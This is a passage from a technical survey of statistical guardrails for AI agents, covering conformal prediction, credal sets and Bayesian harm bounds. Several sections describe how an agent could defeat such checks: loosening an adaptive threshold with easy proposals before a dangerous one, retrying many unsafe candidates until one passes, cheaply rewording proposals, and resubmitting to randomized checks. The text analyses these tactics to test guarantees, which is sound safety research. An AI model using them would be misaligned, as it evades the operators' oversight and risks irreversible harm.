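Adaptive conformal inference responds to an error after it happens. This works well for repair times, where an underestimate sets work back a few hours and improves the next prediction. But if one of the 50 permitted errors destroys the only copy of the company's encryption keys, larger prediction sets afterwards will not bring them back. The average also counts that error the same as a repair that took ten minutes longer than the limit.

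The update rule makes the guardrail less strict after a run of rounds without errors. In the example, 900 such rounds raise the level from 5% to 50%, so the threshold drops from the 95th percentile of the recorded scores to the median. An agent could lower the threshold by proposing only easy deletions for a while, and then propose a dangerous one. The long-run guarantee would still hold, because it allows for an error at that point.

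A target of zero would avoid this only by blocking everything. A finite limit that is too high for any deletion to pass also blocks every deletion, and because blocked actions have no outcomes, the company then has no basis for the next update. For irreversible harm, a guardrail needs a bound that holds before each action runs, which again requires assumptions about the next case.

### An agent that keeps trying

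Suppose a check passes each unsafe action with probability 1%. An agent generates 100 unsafe candidates and runs any that pass. If the check's errors on them are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

With 500 candidates, the probability is over 99%. If the candidates are nearly identical, the check will tend to produce the same result for all of them, so the probability stays closer to 1%.

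The check still has its stated error rate for each candidate. But marginal coverage applies to a case that is exchangeable with the records, and the action that runs is not, because the agent chose it because it passed the check. Calibrating separately on harmful records does not help, since that guarantee also assumes that the agent did not select the case by whether it passed. Prinster and colleagues make the same point about choosing a policy by its estimated risk, which favours policies whose risk is underestimated.

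One remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of candidates. To keep the total chance at 1% for 100 candidates, the limit for each must be 0.01%. If the company calibrates on harmful cases, it then needs at least 9,999 of them to get a finite threshold, instead of 99. The company also has to know how many candidates there were, including any that the agent tried on its own copy of the guardrail.

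Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, instead calibrate on records that the same selection would have picked. They cite a drug-discovery dataset in which over 30% of the sets that predicted only "active" were wrong, although the nominal error rate was 1%. Their method builds a reference set as follows:

1. Apply the selection rule to the candidates and note which one it selects.
2. Swap that candidate with one of the calibration records and apply the rule again.
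3. Keep the record if the rule now selects it in the candidate's place.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every record, and compute the threshold from the records kept.

If the selection rule uses recorded outcomes, the method repeats this for each possible outcome of the candidate. The new case and the records in the reference set are exchangeable given the selection, so coverage holds for the selected action, not just for an average candidate.

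Suppose the agent always runs the deletion with the lowest predicted repair time out of 100. A record enters the reference set if its prediction is lower than those of the other 99 candidates, and about 2% of records meet this condition. A company with 1,000 records therefore has about 20 to calibrate on. This is enough for a 90% limit, but a 99% limit needs 99 records in the reference set, which requires about 5,000 records in total.

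This would restore the guarantee for the action that runs, as long as the candidates were exchangeable with the records before the selection. But an agent that learns where the guardrail is weak will generate different candidates. The company then needs outcomes from actions that this agent generated and selected, and needs new ones whenever the agent's search improves.

### Betting against exchangeability

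The company can also test whether exchangeability still holds. Each new case gets a conformal p-value, which is the share of all cases so far, including the new one, that score at least as high as the new case, with ties broken at random. Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes tests based on betting against this pattern, starting with a capital of 1. If the bets are fair under exchangeability, the capital is unlikely to grow much unless exchangeability fails.

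A simple bet multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p in each round. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are uniform, the average factor is exactly 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package for such tests, uses α = 0.001, so its test raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1,000.

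The delay depends heavily on when the test started. Suppose every score after a change is higher than all 1,000 scores before it. A test that starts at the moment of the change, with those earlier scores to compare against, typically raises the alarm after three cases. But if the test has been betting throughout the 1,000 earlier cases, its capital has typically shrunk by a factor of about 10^84, and it takes roughly 160 more cases to recover and raise the alarm, during which an agent can do a lot of damage.

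*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) found that conformal detectors had detection delays not significantly worse than those of optimal detectors, which know the distributions before and after the change. But *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that existing conformal detectors are suboptimal and gives examples with long delays. Restarting the bets regularly reduces the problem, and the Python package includes a version that mixes restarted tests.

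*Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change that no bet on the p-values can detect, because they stay uniform. A simple example uses the absolute error as the score. Suppose the world model's errors are normally distributed around zero, and then a change makes them all underestimates without altering their sizes. The p-values stay uniform and a 90% interval still has 90% coverage, but repairs now exceed its upper end 10% of the time instead of 5%.

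Even after a prompt alarm, someone must decide how to respond. The Python package leaves that decision, such as whether to retrain or recalibrate, to the user by design. A cautious company could block all unreviewed actions until it has enough new records.

### When the guardrail changes the data

A prediction is performative when it influences the data it is supposed to predict. For example, loan applicants adjust their finances to a bank's credit model, and an agent may similarly adjust its proposals to a guardrail.

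Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, ask the user to list the alterations people might make to their inputs. For a guardrail, these could be different ways of describing the same deletion. The method computes each record's score under every listed alteration and calibrates on the highest, so coverage holds under all the listed alterations at once. If the real alteration is not on the list, the guaranteed coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between it and the closest listed one. This distance can be 1 even when the agent's wording differs only slightly from a listed version, so Csillag and colleagues recommend including some randomness in the listed alterations. They also assume that altering the input leaves the outcome unchanged, which is reasonable if the agent describes the same command differently but not if it switches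 to a different command.

Loosening a guardrail gradually makes the agent's reaction easier to allow for. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start from a threshold λ so strict that no loss can occur. At each step, they collect cases under the current threshold and move to the loosest one for which

average loss + margin for sampling error + τ × (size of the step) ≤ limit.

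The last term allows for the change in behaviour that the new threshold will cause. For example, with a limit of 5%, an average loss of 1%, a sampling margin of 1% and a τ of 1.5, the threshold can move by at most 0.02. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the expected loss stays under the limit at every step, even after behaviour changes in response to each new threshold.

The guarantee requires τ to be at least as large as the true sensitivity of the losses to the threshold, which is usually unknown. Li and colleagues ran a simulation with real credit data in which applicants lowered their estimated risk by 0.3 whenever this won them automatic approval. With 2,000 cases per step and a 30% limit, they measured a sensitivity of at most 1.38. The method kept the loss within the limit when τ was above 1.38, and also for some smaller values. A second version limited the average of the worst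 10% of losses, which is closer to what a harm bound needs, but it used 10,000 cases per step. To evaluate looser thresholds, both versions need the outcomes of cases that the current threshold rejects. The credit dataset contains these outcomes, but a guardrail's own records would not.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study a robot that keeps a conformal safety margin from other moving agents. Changing the margin changes how the other agents move, which changes the robot's prediction errors. The robot recalibrates on new trajectories, moves with the new margin, and repeats the process. This converges if each change in the distribution of trajectories causes a smaller change in the next round. In simulations with two and three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods. However, the safety guarantee applies to the stable end point,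 and each earlier margin is calibrated to how the other agents behaved under the margin before it.

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study how much data such a stable point requires. They measure feedback by a number L, where changing the predictor by some distance changes the distribution of the data by at most L times that distance. For L below 1, reaching a given accuracy takes about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as without feedback, which is 4 times for L = 0.5 and 100 times for L = 0.9.

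Feedback magnifies small differences. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.5% plus 0.9 times the rate the guardrail predicts, perhaps because staff stop sending routine deletions through a guardrail that predicts a lot of harm. The predicted and true rates then match only at 5%. If the 0.5% is instead 0.6%, they match at 6%. To tell a final rate of 5% from one of 6%, the company has to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the data.

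If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every such environment with a finite amount of data, unless it sometimes outputs the set of all possible outcomes. The proof uses two environments that produce almost identical data, although harm eventually becomes nearly certain in one and nearly impossible in the other. Particular environments with strong feedback may still be manageable, but the company cannot tell from the records alone that it is in one of them.

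In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, bringing the excess error below 2 percentage points took roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97 cases, which is about 200 without feedback (L = 0) and 1,300 at L = 0.7. In a partly simulated credit-scoring task with a 90% coverage target, calibrating on old data left coverage well below the target as applicants manipulated their features more strongly. Retraining repeatedly and then recalibrating kept coverage close to 90%, with wider intervals.

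Mahrous and Di Pietro conclude that when L is 1 or more, more data will not help and the remedy is to weaken the feedback. In their model of strategic behaviour, L is large when manipulation is easy, and an AI agent can reword a proposal with almost no effort. A guardrail that uses access logs the agent cannot edit should therefore be easier to calibrate than one that uses the agent's own description of the folder.

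## Credal sets built or corrected by conformal prediction, 2022 to 2026

A guardrail often compares a probability of harm with a limit, but conformal prediction usually returns a set of outcomes, so several researchers have adapted it to produce probabilities or credal sets. The resulting guarantees hold even if the world model is wrong, but they are easy to mistake for bounds on the probability that a particular action does harm.

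### Two probabilities instead of one

The forerunner of this work is Venn-Abers prediction, which applies to binary events. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, built it on isotonic regression, which turns a model's scores into event rates that never fall as the score rises. Isotonic regression groups cases with neighbouring scores, gives each group its observed rate, and merges two adjacent groups if the one with higher scores has the lower rate.

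Suppose the company has records of 100 deletions. The world model gave 50 of them a harm probability of 1%, and one did harm. It gave 40 a probability of 5%, and four did harm. It gave the remaining ten a probability of 20%, and five did harm. Isotonic regression replaces the model's three estimates with 2%, 10% and 50%.

For a new deletion, the method fits this regression twice. The first fit adds the deletion to the records labelled harmless, and the resulting harm rate of its group is p₀. The second adds it labelled harmful, which gives p₁. The original version also retrains the underlying model for each label. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) introduced a faster version, used in this example, that keeps the model fixed.

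| Model's estimate for the new deletion | p₀ | p₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, lower than in any record | 0% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| 20% | 45% | 55% |
| 60%, higher than in any record | 45% | 100% |

The gap between the two numbers shows how much a single record could change the answer. It is wide where the company has few comparable records.

Vovk and Petej proved that one of the two numbers is perfectly calibrated if the cases are independent draws from one distribution. The calibrated number is p₁ if the deletion turns out to be harmful and p₀ if it does not. An example with 40 recorded cases and one new case shows why. Suppose five of the 41 cases are harmful. Each of the 41 is equally likely to be the new one. If the new case is harmful, the recorded cases include four harmful ones, and p₁ is 5/41. If it is harmless, they include five, and p₀ is 5/41. The selected number is 5/41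 either way, which is the chance that the new case is harmful. The guardrail cannot make this selection because it has to decide before anyone knows the outcome.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the interval from p₀ to p₁ as guaranteed to contain the true probability, but the theorem does not imply this. Suppose the company has records of 40 deletions with an estimate of 5%, and 10% of all such deletions do harm. Leaving aside merged groups, the interval contains 10% only if exactly four of the 40 did harm, which happens 21% of the time. With 4,000 records, the interval contains 10% only about 2% of the time, although p₀ and p₁ are then usually close to 10%. The 10% is itself an average over deletions with the same estimate, so the true probability for a particular deletion may differ.

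The exact guarantee for the interval is that the overall harm rate lies between the average of the lower numbers and the average of the upper ones. Vovk and Petej also proved that, under mild conditions, any method that treats the records symmetrically and has their calibration property must contain a predictor of this general type.

In tests on nine datasets with six kinds of classifier, the method usually improved the classifier's probabilities. Vovk and Petej had to merge the two numbers into one to score the method, but they advised against this in practice because the gap between them carries information about uncertainty. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) extended the method to numerical outcomes, and *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) extended it to other loss functions.

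### A credal set made of p-values

Conformal prediction gives every candidate outcome a p-value, which is the share of cases at least as strange as the new case would be if it had that outcome. Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, proposed treating these p-values as plausibilities. The upper probability of an event is the highest p-value of any outcome in it, and the lower probability is one minus the upper probability of the event's complement. The credal set consists of every distribution that gives no event more than its upper probability. At least one outcome must have a p-value of 1, a condition they call consonance.

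Suppose two of the company's 99 recorded deletions did harm, and its world model makes the same prediction for every deletion. The score is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. If the new deletion did harm, three of the 100 cases would have a score of 1, so the p-value for harm is 0.03. All 100 cases score at least 0, so the p-value for no harm is 1. The lower probability of harm is therefore 0 and the upper probability is 0.03, and the credal set contains every distribution with a harm probability in that range.

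For any event and any level α, Cella and Martin proved that

P(upper probability of the event ≤ α, and the event happens) ≤ α.

If the event happens even though its upper probability is at most α, then the outcome that occurred has a p-value of at most α. By exchangeability, the probability of this is at most α. Therefore, out of 10,000 proposals, on average at most 300 will both receive an upper harm probability of 3% or less and cause harm.

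This gives little information about the deletion at hand. Suppose 4% of folders hold the only copy of some encryption keys, deleting one of these does harm half the time, and other deletions are harmless. The overall harm rate is then 2%, so two harmful cases in 99 is about what we would expect. If the new folder holds the only copy of some keys, its upper harm probability is 3%, but its actual chance of harm is 50%. The guarantee still holds, because only 2% of all proposals do harm.

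Like marginal coverage, the guarantee allows a much higher harm rate among the deletions that the guardrail lets through. In *Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems*, Cella and Martin (2021) extended the method to cases with inputs, such as a folder's size and age, and noted that its validity is still marginal.

They argue that a predictor needs upper and lower probabilities to have this property. In one simulation, they drew five observations from a uniform distribution between −5 and 5 and asked whether the next would fall between 3 and 5. A normal Bayesian model and a much more flexible Bayesian model both violated the inequality at some levels. They conclude that no method that outputs a single distribution can satisfy the inequality for every event and every true process.

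A credal set of hypotheses also satisfies the inequality if it contains the true process, and its upper probability then bounds the chance of harm given the data. The credal set built from p-values lacks this stronger property but assumes only exchangeability.

### When every outcome looks strange

With a finite list of outcomes, the largest p-value can be less than 1. Cella and Martin illustrate this with data on 39 alligators from a Florida lake, predicting each animal's main food from its length. For a two-metre alligator, the p-values were 0.6 for invertebrates, 0.5 for fish and 0.3 for other food. One fix is to divide all the p-values by the largest, which gives 1, 0.83 and 0.5. Another is to raise only the largest to 1. Both preserve validity, and Cella and Martin prefer the second because it gives smaller prediction sets.

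Dividing both p-values by the larger one is safer for a guardrail than raising the larger one to 1. Suppose the p-values are 0.02 for harm and 0.03 for no harm. Either outcome would be stranger than nearly everything in the records, and an ordinary conformal prediction set would be empty. Dividing by 0.03 gives an upper harm probability of 67%, and the guardrail blocks the action. Raising 0.03 to 1 leaves the upper harm probability at 2%, and the guardrail allows the action.

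### The same region by another route

A credal set can produce a prediction set called the imprecise highest density region, which is the smallest set of outcomes to which every distribution in the credal set gives a probability of at least 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) proves that, under exchangeability and consonance, this region is the same as the conformal prediction set when the credal set is built from the p-values.

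In the harm example, every distribution in the credal set gives "no harm" a probability of at least 97%, so at a 95% target the region contains only "no harm". The conformal set keeps outcomes with a p-value above 0.05, so it also contains only "no harm". At a 99% target, each method returns both outcomes.

The equivalence lets conformal sets be interpreted in terms of probabilities but does not strengthen their guarantee. Caprio and colleagues also infer from earlier work by Martin that the credal set contains the true distribution, although they note that he did not show this explicitly. For a given set of records, the credal set can exclude the true distribution, even if there are no differences between folders. If 5% of deletions do harm, about one in eight sets of 99 records contains two or fewer harmful deletions. The upper probability is then 3% or less, so the credal set excludes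 the true value of 5%.

Caprio (2025), in *Towards cardinal uncertainty quantification in AI*, argues that credal sets are useful for measuring uncertainty. Doubling some measures of a credal set's size means twice as much uncertainty, which is not true of doubling the length of a conformal interval. He also reports that if the conformal score comes from a Bayesian posterior predictive distribution, the conformal region and a region based on that distribution agree in the limit of many data, under further technical conditions. This result cannot extend to the ordinary 90% interval of every misspecified model, since the interval from the earlier repair-time model had 59% coverage.

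### Covering the true distribution

Another approach calibrates the credal set directly, so that it contains the true distribution of outcomes at a stated rate. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) does this with records that are each labeled with a probability distribution instead of a single outcome. A deletion, for example, would be labeled "2% probability of harm" rather than "no harm".

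1. Train a model to predict the distribution for each case.
2. For each calibration case, measure the distance between the predicted and the true distribution.
3. Take the usual conformal threshold of these distances.
4. For a new case, output every distribution within that distance of the prediction.

With two outcomes, a natural distance is the difference between the model's harm probability and the true one. Suppose the company has 99 calibration cases and the 90th smallest difference is 3 percentage points. If the model gives a new deletion a 1% probability of harm, the credal set runs from 0 to 4%. Under exchangeability, such sets contain the true harm probability in at least 90% of cases. In those cases, the upper end bounds the deletion's chance of harm, given the recorded description of the folder.

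Barber's limit on intervals for harm probabilities does not apply here, because it concerns records of outcomes, and these records contain the probabilities themselves. These probabilities are hard to get. Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on ChaosNLI, where many people judged the relation between the same two sentences and their votes form a distribution. To get a comparable distribution, a company would have to repeat the same deletion on identical copies of a server. It would need about 1,500 repetitions for each folder to estimate a harm probability of 1% to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence.

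### Labels from people who disagree

Expert votes are easier to collect than repeated trials, but they measure experts' opinions rather than how often each outcome occurs. Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, consider cases such as skin conditions, where experts disagree and nobody knows the right label for certain. They combine the experts' opinions into a distribution for each case and calibrate on those distributions. A distribution's score is the average of the model's per-label scores, weighted by the distribution's probabilities, and the credal set contains every distribution that scores above a threshold.

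The coverage guarantee is relative to how the opinions are combined. If two of three engineers call a deletion harmless and the third calls it harmful, the deletion's label is a harm probability of one third. The guarantee then applies to the distribution such a panel would give for the next folder. If no engineer knows about the encryption keys, that distribution will be wrong even if the credal set covers it.

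Caprio and colleagues predict the smallest set of labels to which every distribution in the credal set assigns probability at least 1 − δ. If the credal set misses the true label distribution with probability at most α, the label set contains the true label with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), or 90.25% when α and δ are both 5%.

They also state a version of Cella and Martin's inequality, in which the probability that an event has an upper probability of at most δ and still happens is at most δ/(1 − α). This bound does not hold in general. Suppose the model gives every deletion a 0.5% probability of harm, but 91% of deletions are certain to be harmless and 9% are certain to do harm. If the model's probabilities are used as the per-label scores, the harmless cases score 0.995 and the harmful ones 0.005. With α at 10% and plenty of records, the threshold is 0.995, because fewer than 10%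 of cases score lower. Only the distribution that gives "no harm" a probability of 1 reaches this threshold, so every deletion has an upper harm probability of 0. Yet 9% of deletions do harm, which exceeds the stated bound of 1.1% for δ = 1%.

The correct bound is δ + α, here 11%, because nothing limits the harm when the credal set misses the true distribution. A company that wants a total limit of 0.1% would have to keep both δ and α below 0.1%. Keeping the credal set's miss rate that low requires at least 1,000 calibration cases, each labelled with a distribution.

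### Valid, partly valid and unverified credal sets

Many credal predictors come with no calibration. A common one trains several neural networks and uses all mixtures of their predictions as the credal set. In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) ask what prediction sets such a predictor can support. They call a credal set valid if it contains the true label distribution for the given case.

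Suppose a valid credal set gives label A a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1. The set {A, B} has at least 90% coverage for this case, whichever distribution in the credal set is true. A single distribution chosen from the credal set could not guarantee this.

Their method, Bernoulli prediction sets, includes each label k with a probability b_k. It chooses these probabilities to make the expected size of the set as small as possible, subject to

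b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + b_K p_K ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution p in the credal set. It is enough to check the corners, which in the neural-network example are the individual networks' predictions, so a standard linear programming solver can find the answer. If the credal set shrinks, the expected size of the prediction set cannot grow.

For the folder in the first server example, the upper and lower probabilities of harm were 0.2 and 0.001. At a 90% target, the method always includes "no harm" and includes "harm" at random with probability 0.5, since 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. A guardrail that allows the deletion only when the set excludes "harm" would allow it half the time, so the chance that the deletion runs and does harm is at most 10%. But the random draw contains no information about the folder, so a deletion that runs still has up to a 20% chance of doing harm. An agent that submits the same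 proposal five times also has about a 97% chance of getting it approved at least once, unless the company makes one draw per folder and reuses it for every proposal.

The guarantee depends on what the company knows about its credal sets:

| Credal sets | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Valid for every case | Coverage of at least 1 − α in every case |
| Valid for at least a share 1 − ε of cases | Coverage of at least 1 − α in at least a share 1 − ε of cases |
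| Unverified | None without calibration. After calibration, a new case has coverage of at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − β |

The first guarantee does not contradict the impossibility theorem for conditional coverage, because it relies on validity, which is a strong assumption about the distribution. Javanmardi and colleagues say that no existing method provides validity in practice, so they tested this case only on artificial data. The second guarantee can come from calibrated credal sets like those of the 2024 paper.

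For unverified sets, the method raises its internal coverage target until at least ⌈(1 − β)(n + 1)⌉ of the n calibration cases reach a true coverage of 1 − α. This applies conformal risk control, which keeps the expected value of a chosen loss under a limit. The method again needs calibration cases with known distributions. If both α and β are 10%, the guarantee implies an average coverage of only 81%.

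Tests of the second case on CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes, used a coverage target of 90%. With credal sets valid for 80% of images, 93% of images met the target, and the prediction sets averaged 1.72 labels. More images met the target than the theory requires because a prediction set can cover the truth even if the credal set it was built from does not. With credal sets valid for 90% of images, 97% met the target, but the average prediction set grew to 6.55 labels.

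The next table shows the third case, which uses sets of neural networks with unknown validity. Each cell gives the share of cases with at least 90% coverage, followed by the average set size. The calibration target for this share was 90%.

| Data | No calibration | Calibrated on single labels | Calibrated on distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 labels | 52%, 1.09 | 52%, 1.09 | 90%, 1.45 |
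| ChaosNLI, 3 labels | 61%, 2.00 | 90%, 2.35 | 91%, 2.40 |
| QualityMRI, 2 labels | 33%, 1.36 | 77%, 1.81 | 94%, 1.93 |

For CIFAR-10, the uncalibrated sets already had 90% coverage on average, although coverage was below 90% for nearly half of the images. Calibration on single labels changed nothing, because one label per image is only enough to measure average coverage. For QualityMRI, a medical image dataset, calibration on distributions met its target by returning both labels at least 93% of the time, so a guardrail using such sets would block nearly every action.

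### Probability boxes far from the data

All of these guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation under Limited Data*, try to go beyond this limit by widening the credal set as a case gets further from the data. They use probability boxes, which give an upper and a lower bound on the probability that a numerical outcome is at most t, for every t. For repair times, a box might bound the probability of finishing within eight hours between 0.7 and 0.95, so the upper probability of a longer repair is 0.3.

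The method starts from any model that outputs a distribution or a box.

1. Compute how far each calibration case lies from the centre of the training data, adjusting for the spread and correlation of the inputs.
2. Measure the gap between the prediction and the observed outcome. For a predicted distribution and a single observed number, this is the average distance between the two.
3. Fit two polynomials that enclose these gaps from above and below as a function of distance from the centre.
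4. For a new case within the range of the training data, take the midpoint between the polynomials as the allowance for error. Beyond that range, take the upper polynomial.
5. Output a box that contains every distribution whose average distance from the prediction is within the allowance.

Suppose the model predicts a repair of exactly one hour and the allowance is 0.7 hours. A distribution that puts 90% on one hour and 10% on eight hours is 0.7 hours away on average, so it is just within the allowance. The upper probability of an eight-hour repair is therefore 10%. An allowance of seven hours would raise it to 100%.

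Chen and Ferson tested the method on eight standard regression datasets. They trained on cases near the centre, held out the distant ones, and repeated each test 20 times. With half of the training data, the boxes contained essentially every outcome, for both near and distant cases. The table compares this with the coverage of one of their baselines, an ordinary mixture of the base model's predictions. Breadth is the area between the box's two bounds, divided by the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles of the outcomes.

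| Dataset | Mixture's coverage, distant cases | Breadth of box, near cases | Breadth of box, distant cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 89% | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| Boston | 94% | 1.45 | 2.30 |
| Kin8nm | 100% | 4.05 | 4.39 |
| Energy | 100% | 3.32 | 6.41 |
| Wine | 100% | 3.39 | 8.63 |
| Concrete | 99% | 2.49 | 13.0 |
| Power Plant | 100% | 65.4 | 75.0 |
| Naval Propulsion | 100% | 235 | 242 |

On five of the eight datasets, the mixture's coverage of distant cases already rounded to 100%, so the boxes could not raise it noticeably. The clearest gain was on Yacht, where coverage rose from 89% to 100% with a fairly narrow box. Another baseline, a single network that predicts a mean and a variance, covered only 15% to 86% of distant cases.

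The polynomials' statistical coverage guarantee applies only to new cases from the same source as the calibration cases, which by definition excludes distant cases. The extrapolation assumes that errors keep growing along the fitted curve and depend on distance in the same way in every direction. If errors rise by half an hour per unit of distance within the records but jump once a folder spans two servers, the curve will be too low. Distance also has to reflect whatever makes a case dangerous. A folder with encryption keys can have an ordinary size and age, so the method would treat it as familiar.

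For comparison, an interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile of past outcomes ignores the inputs, has a breadth of 1 and covers about 90% of similar cases. Even for near cases, seven of the eight boxes were broader than this, although they also covered more. If repair times usually fall between half an hour and ten and a half hours, a breadth of 242 means an interval of 2,420 hours, or about 100 days. A guardrail with an eight-hour limit could not use such an interval to tell safe deletions from unsafe ones and would block them all.

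Some of this breadth depends on what the user rules out in advance. In the one-hour example, the upper probability of a repair lasting at least t hours is 0.7/(t − 1), which falls so slowly that the area of the box is infinite unless repair times have a maximum. Chen and Ferson let users add such limits, and known averages or shapes. A company that knows it can restore any server from backup within two days could narrow its boxes considerably.

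A box that widens sharply can at least indicate that an action is unfamiliar. The breadth grew fivefold on the Concrete dataset but only 3% on Naval Propulsion, where the change would hardly serve as a warning. A company that only wants to block unfamiliar actions could use the distance itself.

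## Harm bounds from Bayesian and credal world models, 2024 to 2026

Conformal credal sets get their guarantee from records of similar cases. A Bayesian can instead build a credal set from every theory that the evidence leaves plausible enough. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., released in 2024 and presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence) proves that the highest harm probability in such a set is an upper bound on the true probability. The bound covers actions that nobody has tried, but it requires the true theory to be among the hypotheses from the start.

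### The bound for independent data

The simpler of the two theorems assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d.). For a proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory. The theory with the largest product is the "cautious" theory, and its harm probability is the bound.

In the first server example, the posterior is 0.6 for stale copies, 0.3 for the monthly report and 0.1 for the live service, with harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2. Multiplying each posterior by its harm probability gives 0.0006, 0.003 and 0.02. The live service has the largest product, so it is the cautious theory, and the bound is its harm probability, 0.2.

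The bound holds whenever the true theory has the highest posterior probability, because another theory can then have a larger product of posterior and harm probability only if it gives a higher harm probability. With i.i.d. data and a countable set of distinct theories, the true theory's posterior probability eventually becomes and stays the highest, with probability one. From then on, the bound holds for every action.

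The theorem doesn't give a time by which that happens. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory against a rival by the relative entropy between their predictions. If the true theory starts out 2^100 times less probable than a simpler rival, and the relative entropy is 0.01 nats per observation, the two become equally probable after about 6,900 observations. Until then the bound can be far too low. For instance, suppose the rival has a posterior of 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.1, while the true theory has a posterior of 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.5. The rival has the larger product of posterior and harm probability (0.09 against 0.05), so the bound is the rival's harm probability, 0.1.

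### The bound for any sequence of data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are not i.i.d. In the second theorem, each theory assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations, so the theorem can cover drift or an agent that adapts to the guardrail. The true theory may never become the most probable one in this setting, but Bengio and colleagues show that its posterior probability is unlikely ever to fall very far below its prior.

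The proof uses one divided by the true theory's posterior probability. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of this number never rises. Suppose two theories start at 1/2 each, so the number starts at 2. The true theory gives an event a probability of 80%, and its rival gives it 40%. If the event happens, the true theory's posterior rises to 2/3 and the number falls to 1.5. If it doesn't, the posterior falls to 1/4 and the number rises to 4. The expected value is still 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2. By Ville's inequality, which also underlies the betting tests for exchangeability, the chance that the number ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Setting δ to 0.01 gives a probability of at least 99% that the true theory's posterior never drops below a hundredth of its prior.

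The guardrail can therefore keep the true theory in view by keeping every theory above a low enough cutoff α:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Divide each theory's posterior by the total posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones.
3. Keep the theory if the result is at least α.
4. Use the highest harm probability among the theories kept.

If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set forever, and the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true harm probability for every action at every time. In the folder example, each theory has a prior of 1/3, so a failure probability of 10% requires α below 0.033. The ratios in step 2 are 1, 0.33 and 0.1, which are all above this cutoff, so all three theories stay and the bound is again 0.2.

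The kept theories' predictions form a credal set, and the bound is its upper probability. The relative-likelihood rule for choosing a credal set compared theories only by how well they fit the data. The rule used here also uses the prior, which lets it guarantee that the set contains the truth.

For a guardrail, the guarantee has an advantage over marginal coverage, under which an agent that tries enough candidates can pass a conformal check by luck. As long as the true theory stays in the set, no action's true harm probability exceeds the bound, however many actions the agent tries. The risks of the actions that run still add up. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions, each with a 10% probability of harm, have about a 93% probability of causing harm at least once.

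They also prove a bound that needs no set. It equals the largest product of a theory's posterior and its harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. For the folder and a failure probability of 1%, this gives 0.02/0.0033, or about 6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound with the set is much tighter but much harder to compute, because approximating the set is harder than approximating the posterior.

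### What the true theory's prior costs

The cutoff is easy to choose with three theories and equal priors. A realistic world model must include far more theories, and the usual prior probability of a theory halves with each extra bit needed to write it down.

Suppose the true theory takes 100 bits, which is about twelve characters of plain text. Its prior is 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. For a failure probability of 1%, the cutoff must be below about 8 × 10^−33. If the leading theory has half of the posterior and the rest is spread evenly, the set can hold up to about 6 × 10^31 theories. A theory of a company's servers would take far more than 100 bits. If it took a million bits, about the length of a short book, the cutoff would need to be about 10^−301,032.

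Besides the computational problem, a set this large will contain theories that predict disaster. One example is the leading theory with an added clause such as "except that the next deletion destroys everything". This theory fits all past data as well as the original, so only the length of the clause counts against it. With the cutoff above, it stays in the set if the clause takes no more than about 105 bits. It assigns the next deletion a harm probability of 1, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. More data will not help, since the clause concerns only what has not happened yet.

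Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems. They suggest using a mentor to demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would provide evidence against theories that predict the behaviour will be disastrous. That might work for actions the mentor has demonstrated, but a guardrail also has to evaluate actions the mentor hasn't.

A company could choose a larger cutoff, α, and get a usable guardrail, but it would lose the guarantee. The theorem limits the failure probability to α divided by the true theory's prior. With a cutoff of one in a million and a prior of 2^−100, that limit is about 10^24, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. The true theory's prior is also unknown, because nobody knows which theory is true.

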